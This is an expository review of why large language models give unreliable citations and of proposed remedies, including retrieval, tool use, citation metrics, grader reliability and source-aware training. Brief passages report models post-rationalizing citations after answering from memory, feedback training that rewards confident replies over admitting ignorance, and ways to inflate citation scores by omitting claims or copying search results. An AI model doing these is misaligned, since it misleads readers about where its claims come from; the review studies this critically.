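# Citation training, retrieval and tool use as remedies for unreliable source citations in large language models

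## Citations in model answers and how they fail

Many people now ask large language models questions they would once have taken to a search engine or a library, and the answers often come with citations. Here, a citation is anything an answer offers as the source of a claim, such as a web address, a title, a case number or a quotation. A claim is one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one. Citations matter because they let readers check a claim without trusting the writer, but language models' citations are often unreliable. Some point to works that don't exist, some to real pages that don't support the claim, and some to pages that support the claim but played no part in producing it.

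### How a model can have a fact without its source

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model with weights $\theta$, training maximises

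$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta).$$

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates training with the sentence about the quick brown fox. After "The quick brown fox", training raises the probability of "jumps" relative to some 32,000 alternatives, and after "jumps" it raises the probability of "over".

Language models store facts in their weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model trained on many sentences about the capital of Germany will give "Berlin" a high probability after "The capital of Germany is". Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its weights, without access to a document.

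Next-word prediction doesn't reward a model for keeping track of where a sentence came from. "Berlin" is the right word after "The capital of Germany is" whether the sentence appeared in an encyclopaedia or on a travel blog, and a fact that occurs on thousands of pages has no single origin to remember. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) blame the unreliable citations of current models on standard pre-training, because it makes no provision for attribution. Most people also can't say where they learned most of what they know, including the capital of Germany.

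References follow a regular format of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, so a model can predict a string with all the right parts whether or not the work exists. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such fabrications to the training objective, which favours fluency and plausibility over accuracy. It adds that later training on human feedback can make this worse, particularly when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, because it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident replies. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the fake references in one audit were specific to the topic and correctly formatted, with plausible dates and the names of real researchers.

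### Retrieval, tools and further training

In retrieval augmentation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds the best few to the model's input. The model then predicts its answer from both the question and the passages, so a fact can come from the passages as well as from the weights. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, point out that a standard retrieval system gives no references unless its designers add a mechanism for them. A simple mechanism is to number the passages and instruct the model to write the right number after each claim.

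With tool use, the model directs the search itself. Developers connect it to outside software, such as a search engine, a page reader or a link checker. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or starts its answer. Deep research agents repeat this loop many times before they produce a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the limit was as high as 150 tool calls.

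Supervised fine-tuning comes after pre-training and normally has the same objective, predicting the next token, but developers replace the web crawl with a much smaller and better set of examples. These are typically questions paired with the kind of answer the developers want. If those answers contain well-placed citations, the model learns to write answers of that form.

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers to copy. The model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a now common recipe in which this stage follows next-token prediction. The score may come from a second model that stands in for human preferences, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography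 to AI* (2026) outlines, or from a program that checks whether the final answer is right. A score for the final answer alone ignores the sources, whereas a program computes a citation reward from the citations in the answer.

### Four tests that a citation can fail

A citation should at least point to a source that exists, but studies test this differently. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count a scholarly reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or if the listed authors differ substantially from the real ones. Onweller and colleagues, who study web links, pass a link only if it returns readable content, so a real page behind a paywall fails their check just as an invented address does. Strictly, a fabricated citation is one to a work or page that does not exist.

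Next, the source has to be on topic, because a working link can open a page about something else. Onweller and colleagues gave a language model the claim and the first 5,000 characters of the page, and asked it whether the two were about the same subject.

The third test is whether the source, read on its own, supports the claim. A page on the right subject may give a different figure, or none. Most failures in Onweller and colleagues' experiments were of this kind. Across the 11 commercial models they tested, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check against the facts in the source. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the three figures were 100%, 94% and 48%. The last figure somewhat understates support because the judge also failed uncertain cases, but these would have to be very common to explain a gap of that size.

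Finally, there is the question of whether the model used the source at all. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this citation faithfulness and define it for systems that retrieve documents. Let $A$ be the set of documents the model has retrieved and $s$ a statement in its answer. A citation of document $a$ for $s$ is faithful if

- $a$ is in $A$,
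- $a$ supports $s$, and
- $a$ had a causal effect on $s$.

Their example is the capital of Germany again. A model may take "Berlin" from a retrieved page, or it may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then look for a page that agrees. They call the latter post-rationalization. The finished answer is identical in both cases, down to the citation, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. (Their definition includes support. It helps to keep the two apart, because a model can also draw on a document and misreport it.)

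Someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany may not care whether the model worked from the cited source. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with harder cases, such as legal research and medical questions, where the documents are so complex that it is difficult to check whether they support the answer. Readers in these cases partly trust the answer because they assume the model used the source.

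The following answer is invented, as are the town and sources in it. Each of its four citations fails a different test.

> Marrow Bay closed its beach in June 2019 (A). Water samples contained twelve times the permitted level of *E. coli* (B). The bacteria came from a cracked sewer under Harbour Street (C). Swimming in such water can cause stomach illness (D).

Citation A names an author and page numbers for a journal article on beach closures that does not exist. B links to the town council's list of beach parking charges. C links to a newspaper report about the Harbour Street sewer, in which engineers suspect the crack but have not traced the bacteria to it, so the answer presents their suspicion as a finding. D links to a health agency's leaflet containing exactly this warning, but the model wrote the sentence from its weights and searched for a leaflet afterwards. A careful reader who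 checked all four would catch A, B and C but have no reason to object to D.

These failures leave the reader with one less way to check the claims, though the claims may still be true. The beach, for example, may well have closed in June 2019.

### How many cited works do not exist

Existence is the easiest of the four to check by machine, so it is the one with large-scale figures. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research. They estimate that papers in these collections cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025.

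*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes how Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked whether references were real by searching for their titles. They first set aside references with no explicit title, 18.2% of the data. They looked up the remaining titles in an index built from two large open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording or spelling, and matched 95.1% of them. For the rest, a small language model removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic material and re-extracted titles that the software had garbled, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched Google Scholar and counted a title as real if the work itself appeared there or if at least three records cited it. A single citing record was not enough, because a fabricated reference can enter Google Scholar through the paper that contains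 it.

A title that fails all of these checks may still be real. Some references were unmatched long before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure venues. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched rate in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the ordinary error rate, held the mix of cited venues constant, and counted only the excess in later months. If $R_t$ is the number of references in month $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ the excess rate, the estimated number of non-existent works is $N_t = R_t \cdot \epsilon_t$. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The data end there, and the figures for the final months of 2025 come from a fitted exponential curve, so the annual total is partly a forecast.

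The method estimates the total number of non-existent references without identifying individual ones. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections, and the share they judged non-existent agreed with the estimate to within sampling error in every collection. The link to language models is correlational but fairly strong, with more non-existent references in research fields that show more signs of AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44). If anything, the total undercounts bad references, because a reference with a real title and the wrong authors is not counted.

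Zhao and colleagues found that the rise came mostly from papers in which a small fraction of the references were bad, not from a few careless authors. Peer review removed few of the bad references. They followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the non-existent works were still cited in the published version.

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one paper in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025, and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, find that the share of papers with at least one non-existent reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points depending on the collection, which is at least one paper in fifty. Part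 of the difference is probably due to method, since Topaz's group tried to separate fabrications from formatting discrepancies case by case, while Zhao and colleagues infer their figures from a statistical excess. Both studies show a steep rise in fabricated references, but their actual frequency is much less certain.

Fabricated citations also appear in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm for submitting judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the made-up decisions cited a real case on attorney misconduct as authority on bankruptcy. Damien Charlotin's database lists 1,352 cases involving hallucinated material, and in nearly all of them a court found or implied that a party had relied on that material.

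### Four proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed four ways of making citations more reliable, and they are aimed at different tests.

- Developers can attach an identifier to every training document and teach the model to give the identifier along with the fact, which is aimed at the fourth test, whether the model used the source.
- They can have the model look sources up before it answers, through retrieval or tools, which is aimed at existence and topic.
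- They can use reinforcement learning to reward citations that back their claims, which is aimed at support.
- They can check the citations once the answer is finished and correct what fails, a relative of the search-then-edit workflow in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), which is aimed at the first three tests and comes too late to affect the fourth.

Most research has focused on citations to documents outside the model. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, up to February 2025, 126 concern such citations and only 25 concern citations from the model's weights (some papers cover both). Of those 25, 18 tested how well existing models cite, and the other seven tried to improve a model's citations.

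## How citation quality is measured

Most measures of citation quality assess whether the cited source supports the claim. This is harder to check than whether the source exists, because a person or a model has to read it. These measures are largely based on a test that researchers at Google wrote for human readers.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement s "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source that the system supplied with s.

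The running example is George Harrison's first solo album. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month the album came out, November 1968, but not his age at the time. A reader can work out his age from the dates and would accept "according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out", so the statement counts as supported by the paragraph.

A chatbot is more likely to write "he was 25 years old" than a sentence that names the person and gives the date. Nobody can check this without knowing who "he" is and when he was 25. Annotators therefore first decide whether they understand the sentence in its context. If they do, they judge the full meaning that the context gives it.

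In some cases, reasonable people can disagree about whether a source supports a statement. Suppose a source lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, and the system adds them up to 558 minutes for the trilogy. To accept this total, a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Such disagreements also affect automatic graders, because researchers train and test them on human labels.

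Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of their measure, expecting other measures to cover them. A false statement therefore passes if the source contains the same falsehood.

### Recall, precision and F1

AIS is a judgment about a single statement. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned it into automatic scores for whole answers in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. For each question, the system under test retrieves 100-word passages and writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them. The models they tested are long out of date, but later papers still use or adapt their definitions.

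Citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations fully support them. Let $C$ be the set of passages cited for a sentence $s$, and let $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the passages in $P$, read together, fully support $s$, and 0 otherwise. A sentence counts as supported if it has at least one citation and $\phi(C, s) = 1$.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation $c$ gets no credit if its sentence has failed on recall, and none if it is irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and removing it changes nothing:

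$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1.$$

This rule allows some redundancy. If two passages each support a sentence, both count, because careful writers often give more than one source for an important claim. Both also count if the sentence needs both passages together, since removing either would leave it without full support.

Later papers often merge the two scores into one, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

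$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose another model answers the question about the invented town of Marrow Bay, this time from five numbered passages.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Of these, supporting | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow Bay closed its beach in June 2019. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Water samples contained twelve times the permitted level of *E. coli*. | 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
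| The bacteria came from a cracked sewer. | 3 | none | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Swimming in such water can cause stomach illness. | none | none | 0 | none to count |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Passages 2 and 5 are irrelevant to the sentence about water samples because neither supports it alone, and passage 1 still supports it if either is removed. That leaves two useful citations out of five, so precision is 40%. F1 is about 44%. The uncited sentence about stomach illness lowers recall but does not affect precision.

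The scoring is harsh on partial support. If passage 3 reports that engineers suspect the sewer, it is useful to the reader but scores the same as a page about parking. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related fault. Because their grader can only answer yes or no, a passage that supports half of a sentence counts as irrelevant if the other cited passages support all of it.

Other researchers give credit for partial support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which used human graders, counts a citation that partly supports a sentence if the sentence's citations together support it fully and no single one does. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) scores recall as 0, 0.5 or 1.

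These choices can affect scores more than the differences between systems do. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same GPT-3.5 answers at 39.5% precision under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under its own, while recall barely changes. In *ResearchQA* (2026), the original metric for questions that a model should refuse accepted only citations from a fixed list of passages. Accepting any citation that actually occurs in the paper raised scores by about 65 points, with no change to the models.

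### Entailment models and language-model judges

Human grading is slow and costs money. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites a price of about $15 an hour for about 15 judgements, or a dollar each. The grader $\phi$ is therefore nearly always a model, and there are two main kinds.

An entailment model predicts whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For citations, the premise is the cited passage and the hypothesis is the claim. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters fine-tuned on six collections of premise-hypothesis pairs. It outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis.

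An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence and a cited passage and told it to answer "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". They suggested that it try the sentence with "according to the citation" in front of it, which is the AIS test.

LLM judges can handle partial support and longer passages, but they cost more. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 100 times as much. The judge's scores also varied between runs, and 15% of its outputs contained no usable score.

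Automatic grading often skips the step in which annotators work out what a sentence means in context. ALCE, for example, gives the entailment model one sentence at a time. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which a grader has to check without knowing what "it" refers to.

### How often the graders err

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's automatic citation judgments with human ones and found 85.1% accuracy for recall and 77.6% for precision. When ALCE labelled a citation irrelevant, people agreed only 66% of the time. The average scores were much closer. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, recall was 75.3% in the automatic evaluation and 74.7% in the human one, so most of the individual errors cancelled out.

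In a larger test of graders, AttributionBench, Li and colleagues combined human labels from seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They scored each grader by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the two labels. Random guessing would score about 50%. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached around 80%. The best average scores for any model were 78.5% on the kinds of data used for fine-tuning and 84.2% on other data. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, scored 73% and 79%. In over 66% of the more than 300 GPT-3.5 errors examined, the model overlooked a detail, such as a number or an event, or failed to draw an easy inference.

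Those models are several generations old, and newer judges do better on some material. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast as judges. The judges agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 marked as unsupported 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

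In 2026, Ding and colleagues tested graders on four of the AttributionBench datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a grader scores a random supported claim higher than a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One standard entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims, the best of the eight automatic scorers they tried, but only 0.53 on long answers with long evidence passages. On those long answers, BERTScore, a simple measure of similarity in meaning, scored 0.91, and MiniCheck, an entailment model built for checking sources, scored 0.85. Not all entailment models are therefore as brittle as the first, but a good result on one dataset is evidently a poor predictor of results on another. Claude Opus 4.8 did not drop as sharply on any dataset, with scores from 0.73 to 0.92.

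Ding and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. The two models agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much less closely with the human labels (about 0.47). On questions written by domain experts, they matched the human label 58% and 63% of the time.

This may be partly because the two models share the same blind spots, but the human labels are also sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues traced 26.8% of the errors they analysed to annotators having read the whole web page while the model received an extract. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous and mistaken labels in fact-checking benchmarks.

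Thakur and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how closely GPT-4o's judgements of citations match people's. They worked with TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems by the US standards institute NIST. Human assessors and GPT-4o judged the same citations from 45 systems on a three-level scale. When the assessors worked from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. They chose "no support" for 35% of these citations and GPT-4o for 18%, so GPT-4o looks lenient. In a study of the disagreements, a different person reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both figures are low, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, but it shows that a single human label is a poor standard of truth.

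Agreement rose to 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Some of the increase may have come from assessors deferring to that label. Rankings of whole systems were more robust, with human and machine rankings correlating above 0.79 (Kendall's tau).

Readers also judge citations on more than whether the source supports the sentence. Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5, taking account of redundant citations, missing evidence and source credibility. Scores from a standard entailment-based metric correlated with these ratings at about 0.42 for individual sentences and about 0.25 for whole answers. Their own metric, in which GPT-4o is given the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage, reached 0.73 and 0.67. It had some advantage, because they also designed the rating guidelines. But part of the gap comes from a flaw in ALCE-style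 recall, which counts a sentence as a failure even when there is no retrieved passage to cite for it. About 13% of the sentences in their data were of this kind, because they repeated the question, reasoned from earlier sentences or drew on the model's own knowledge.

All this makes any single figure for "unsupported citations" shaky. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five graders over the same answers from AI research assistants. The share of unsupported citations came out anywhere from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the grader. They had also tried each grader on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

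| Grader | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The most lenient grader accepted almost half of the unsupported claims, and the strictest rejected three quarters of the supported ones. These error rates can't be used to correct the 3% and 18% figures. A grader that wrongly rejects 75% of good citations would flag most of the citations in almost any answer, but the DeBERTa model flagged 18% at most. It must have been far more lenient on the research assistants' answers than on the test claims. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the material.

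The graders also disagreed about which citations to flag. When three of them graded the same 300 cited sentences, one grader accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another had flagged. Goo and colleagues conclude that rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same grader and procedure. Onweller and colleagues also used a language-model judge to produce their support figures, which might have differed by many points with another judge.

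Graders often miss subtle citation errors. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations. About a third were correct, and the rest had nine kinds of errors, most of which annotators had introduced on purpose. Spotting altered numbers and reversed findings doesn't require much understanding of the source. The models had the most trouble when a citation extended a finding too far, such as from Twitter to all social media, or when the source supported only part of the sentence. Letting the models reason first raised their score for naming the type of error by 13 points, but raised their score for telling correct citations from incorrect ones by only 1.4 points.

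People also cite sources that do not properly support their statements. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical papers that put the total rate of these quotation errors at about 25%, so a perfect score would be well above the human norm.

### Known evidence in place of a grader

Citations can be scored without a grader. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) built a benchmark, CiteControl, from questions with checkable answers and a known set of supporting documents. Each citation can then be scored by comparing it with that set.

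This also separates two problems that ALCE does not distinguish. In one of Buchmann and Gurevych's examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model answers "1960", the answer is wrong and no citation can fix it, which they call response failure. If it answers "28 March 2004" but does not cite the document about Kinshasa, the answer is right but the citations are insufficient, which is citation failure. Under ALCE, both answers would have a recall of zero.

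CiteControl's main score, filtered recall, is the share of the known supporting documents that a model cited, measured only on questions the model answered correctly. CiteControl counts only the first few citations, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything. In ALCE, recall is instead a share of sentences.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on four sets of questions, with about 20 documents for each question. Every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95% when one document was enough to answer the question, but all of them did worse when the answer depended on several. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, which has since been superseded, scored 100% on both single-document sets and 87.0% and 93.8% on the other two. Counting only the questions a model answered correctly made a large difference for some models. Qwen3-32B's recall on one of the harder sets was 62.5%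 over all questions and 76.1% over those it got right, so its low overall recall was partly due to questions it answered incorrectly.

On the harder questions, most models cited too few documents. They usually cited the one that contained the answer word for word, but often missed the documents needed for earlier steps. Most models cited better, on average, when no document contained the answer and they had to calculate it, for example as the time between two events. Buchmann and Gurevych suspect that when a document contains the exact answer, models cite it and leave out the others.

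Their remedy, CiteNtion, gives every document a score from three kinds of evidence:

- how probable it was that the model would write a citation to the document,
- how much attention the model paid to the document while writing the answer (attention values are the weights with which a model draws on earlier text as it produces each new token), and
- how well the document matches the question and answer according to a conventional search method.

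A linear formula fitted on training examples combines these scores, and the system cites the highest-scoring documents. The language model needs no retraining. Across six open-weight models, the combination beat the models' own citations by at least 5% on average, in relative terms. Of the three signals, attention was best at finding the document that contained the answer, while search was better at finding the earlier links. The gain is modest, and the method requires access to attention values, which users of commercial models generally don't have.

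Scoring against known evidence can miss valid citations, because the same fact can appear in several places and a model gets no credit for citing a page outside the official list. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) rescored published results for long documents so that equivalent evidence counted, and 11.4% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems flipped. CiteControl's answers also average six words or fewer, so it can't replace a grader for a report of several pages.

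### What a high support score can hide

A support score doesn't depend on whether the model used the source. The health agency's leaflet in the earlier Marrow Bay answer would get the highest score, although the model found it only after writing the answer. Measuring whether the model used a source requires other experiments, such as removing a document and seeing whether the answer changes.

Whether a source supports a sentence does not depend on whether the source is right. Goo and colleagues applied their grader to 843 medical research questions to test whether its verdicts on support matched the correct yes-or-no conclusions. As they had expected, agreement was near chance (kappa 0.02). Support does not depend on the quality of the source either. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model cites the script of a science-fiction film for the concept of inertia. The citation passes because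 the script supports the sentence, even though a physics textbook would be a much better source. When Xu and colleagues' annotators edited citations, 6.7% of their decisions were to add a more credible source, and about as many were to delete a misleading one.

A system can also raise its score by making fewer claims. If the model in the worked example drops its last two sentences, recall rises from 50% to 100% and F1 from 44% to 67%, even though the model has found no new evidence and the reader no longer learns where the bacteria came from. Omitting an unsupported claim is sometimes better, but the score is the same whether the deleted sentence was a guess or the most useful part of the answer.

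Copying a search result earns even higher citation scores. Gao and colleagues used the top result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and got 99.4% for both recall and precision. ChatGPT's recall on the same questions was 73.6%. Copying only the first two sentences scored 98.7%. ALCE's separate scores for fluency and correctness reveal the flaws in these answers. The full passage read unlike a human answer, and the two-sentence version contained less than half as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT's. These flaws would not show up in a paper that reports only citation scores.

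Choosing answers by their support score raises the score more than it improves the citations, even when nobody is trying to game it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured by an entailment model. On one set of questions, recall rose by 8.6 points as measured by the entailment model, but by 4.6 as judged by human graders. On another, it rose by 10.2 points on the automatic measure and 8.9 on the human one.

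## The case for teaching models which documents they learned from

Retrieval gives readers a document they can check, but it doesn't show what the model's weights contain. Khalifa and colleagues object that the model may not rely on the documents it retrieves, and that retrieval offers no way to cite knowledge stored in the weights. They propose training a model to name the training document behind each fact. This is called an internal citation because the model produces it from its weights without looking anything up, whereas an external citation points to a document that the system retrieved while answering.

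Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add practical arguments in *Cite Pretrain*. A search can miss the right document or return misleading ones, and the search service may be slow or unavailable. Retrieval also adds input tokens to every query. They estimate that the retrieval method from the ALCE paper needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question as answering from the weights. The ratio is large partly because a bare question is very short. Training a model to cite from memory is expensive, but developers do it only once.

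Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, points out that scholarly citations give credit and record provenance as well as helping readers check claims. If a model learned a fact from a researcher's dataset, a link to another page found by a search engine doesn't credit the researcher.

### Source-aware training

Khalifa and colleagues made the first attempt at this in 2024. They continued pre-training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 synthetic documents. Each document combined facts about two to four invented people, such as their employers and dates of birth, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier was a string of three-letter pieces from the people's surnames. For example, a document about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

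They then fine-tuned the model on questions with answers and identifiers. For a question $z$, an answer $r$ and an identifier $c$, this stage maximises

$$\log P(r \mid z) + \log P(c \mid r, z),$$

so the model writes its answer first and then predicts the identifier from the question and the answer. The fine-tuning questions covered only half of the documents, and the test questions came from the other half. To cite these correctly, the model had to have linked facts to identifiers during pre-training.

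Whether it did so depended on where the identifier stood in the document:

- **At the start.** The model cited poorly and also gave worse answers, possibly because it had learned to expect an identifier before the facts, and a question doesn't contain one.
- **At the end.** The model answered well but cited poorly.
- **After every sentence.** The model's top choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.
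- **At the end, with recitation.** Khalifa and colleagues trained the model to write out the rest of the document after its answer, and then the identifier. It cited reasonably well.

Putting a document's identifier at the end fails because the model learns to predict it from the entire document, but at test time has only a question and a single fact. When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model can answer "Microsoft Teams", but it lacks the other seven sentences that came before the identifier in training. Repeating the identifier after every sentence ties it to individual facts, and having the model recite the document restores the missing context.

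Both solutions have drawbacks. Repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, because strings like "bro-goo-aus-joh" are not natural language. Recitation makes every answer longer.

The 47.3% also leaves out questions the model got wrong. It answered 88.8% correctly, so it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions. The 47.3% fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

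If identifiers are made from surnames, a model could guess them from the surname in a question. To test for this, Khalifa and colleagues took 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname and compared the ten most likely identifiers for each question. The average overlap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model was not simply matching surnames.

Two other results matter for larger systems. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, and the model needed to see each document several times with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying the same fact into different documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

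### Active Indexing

Real documents are longer and messier than these, and they express the same fact in many ways. Huang and colleagues therefore built a corpus of about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, web pages, arXiv papers and RepliQA, a collection of fictional documents that the models could not have seen before.

The researchers used document titles as identifiers. In a preliminary test on scientific papers, a small Llama model given a paper's text ranked the right title first 53.3% of the time. When the identifiers were numbers that encoded the paper's topic, it ranked the right one first 2.0% of the time. Where titles were missing or duplicated, a language model wrote new ones.

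The baseline, passive indexing, appends the document's title to each stretch of 768 tokens and otherwise leaves pre-training unchanged. The proposed method, Active Indexing, adds two kinds of synthetic text.

To create forward data, which goes from source to fact, a language model lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. It then writes questions that each name the document and one of these items, along with detailed answers. One example asks how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is connected to Jack Arnold's career, according to the document "Jack Arnold (director)".

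Backward data teaches the model to go from a fact to its source. Software groups a passage with related ones from other documents, two to four passages in all. A language model then writes a task that requires information from several of these passages, and an answer that gives the source's title after each claim. The task doesn't mention any documents, so the model being trained has to supply the titles.

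The forward data (1.28 billion tokens) and backward data (1.47 billion) added 2.75 billion tokens in total, about seven times the size of the original corpus. Small models wrote much of this text, and it contains errors. The Jack Arnold example, for instance, dates *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s, although the series ran from 1971 to 1973. After this stage, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer questions with citations.

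The last component is restricted decoding, which Khalifa and colleagues also used. While the model is writing a citation, software blocks every token that cannot continue a title in the corpus, so the model can't cite a title that isn't in the corpus. For example, if the only titles that begin with "Marrow Bay" are "Marrow Bay Beach Closures" and "Marrow Bay Parking Charges", the model can follow "Marrow Bay" only with "Beach" or "Parking".

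### How often the internal citations were right

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. For Wikipedia and web pages, an entailment model checked whether the cited document supported the claim. For arXiv papers and RepliQA, the citation had to match the document the question came from. The table gives citation precision in percent.

| Source of the questions | Fine-tuning only | Passive indexing | Forward data | Backward data | Forward and backward |
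|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (ASQA) | 20.0 | 24.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| Web pages (ELI5) | 5.9 | 8.9 | 18.6 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| arXiv papers (SciQAG) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| Fictional documents (RepliQA) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 21.6 | 24.4 |

Passive indexing achieved very little outside Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the model could already cite fairly often because an article's title is usually the name of the thing in question. Adding the identifier after each fact had worked on the invented biographies but scored only 2.5% on both arXiv papers and RepliQA. Most of the improvement came from the backward data, which closely resembles the test task.

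Even with Active Indexing, most citations were wrong. Larger models did better, but the highest precision in the main experiments was 40.9%, for Qwen-2.5-14B on Wikipedia questions. The scores for arXiv papers and RepliQA are somewhat too low, because a model gets no credit for citing another document that also supports the answer. In a check of one RepliQA model, this happened in 7% of examples, too few to change the overall result.

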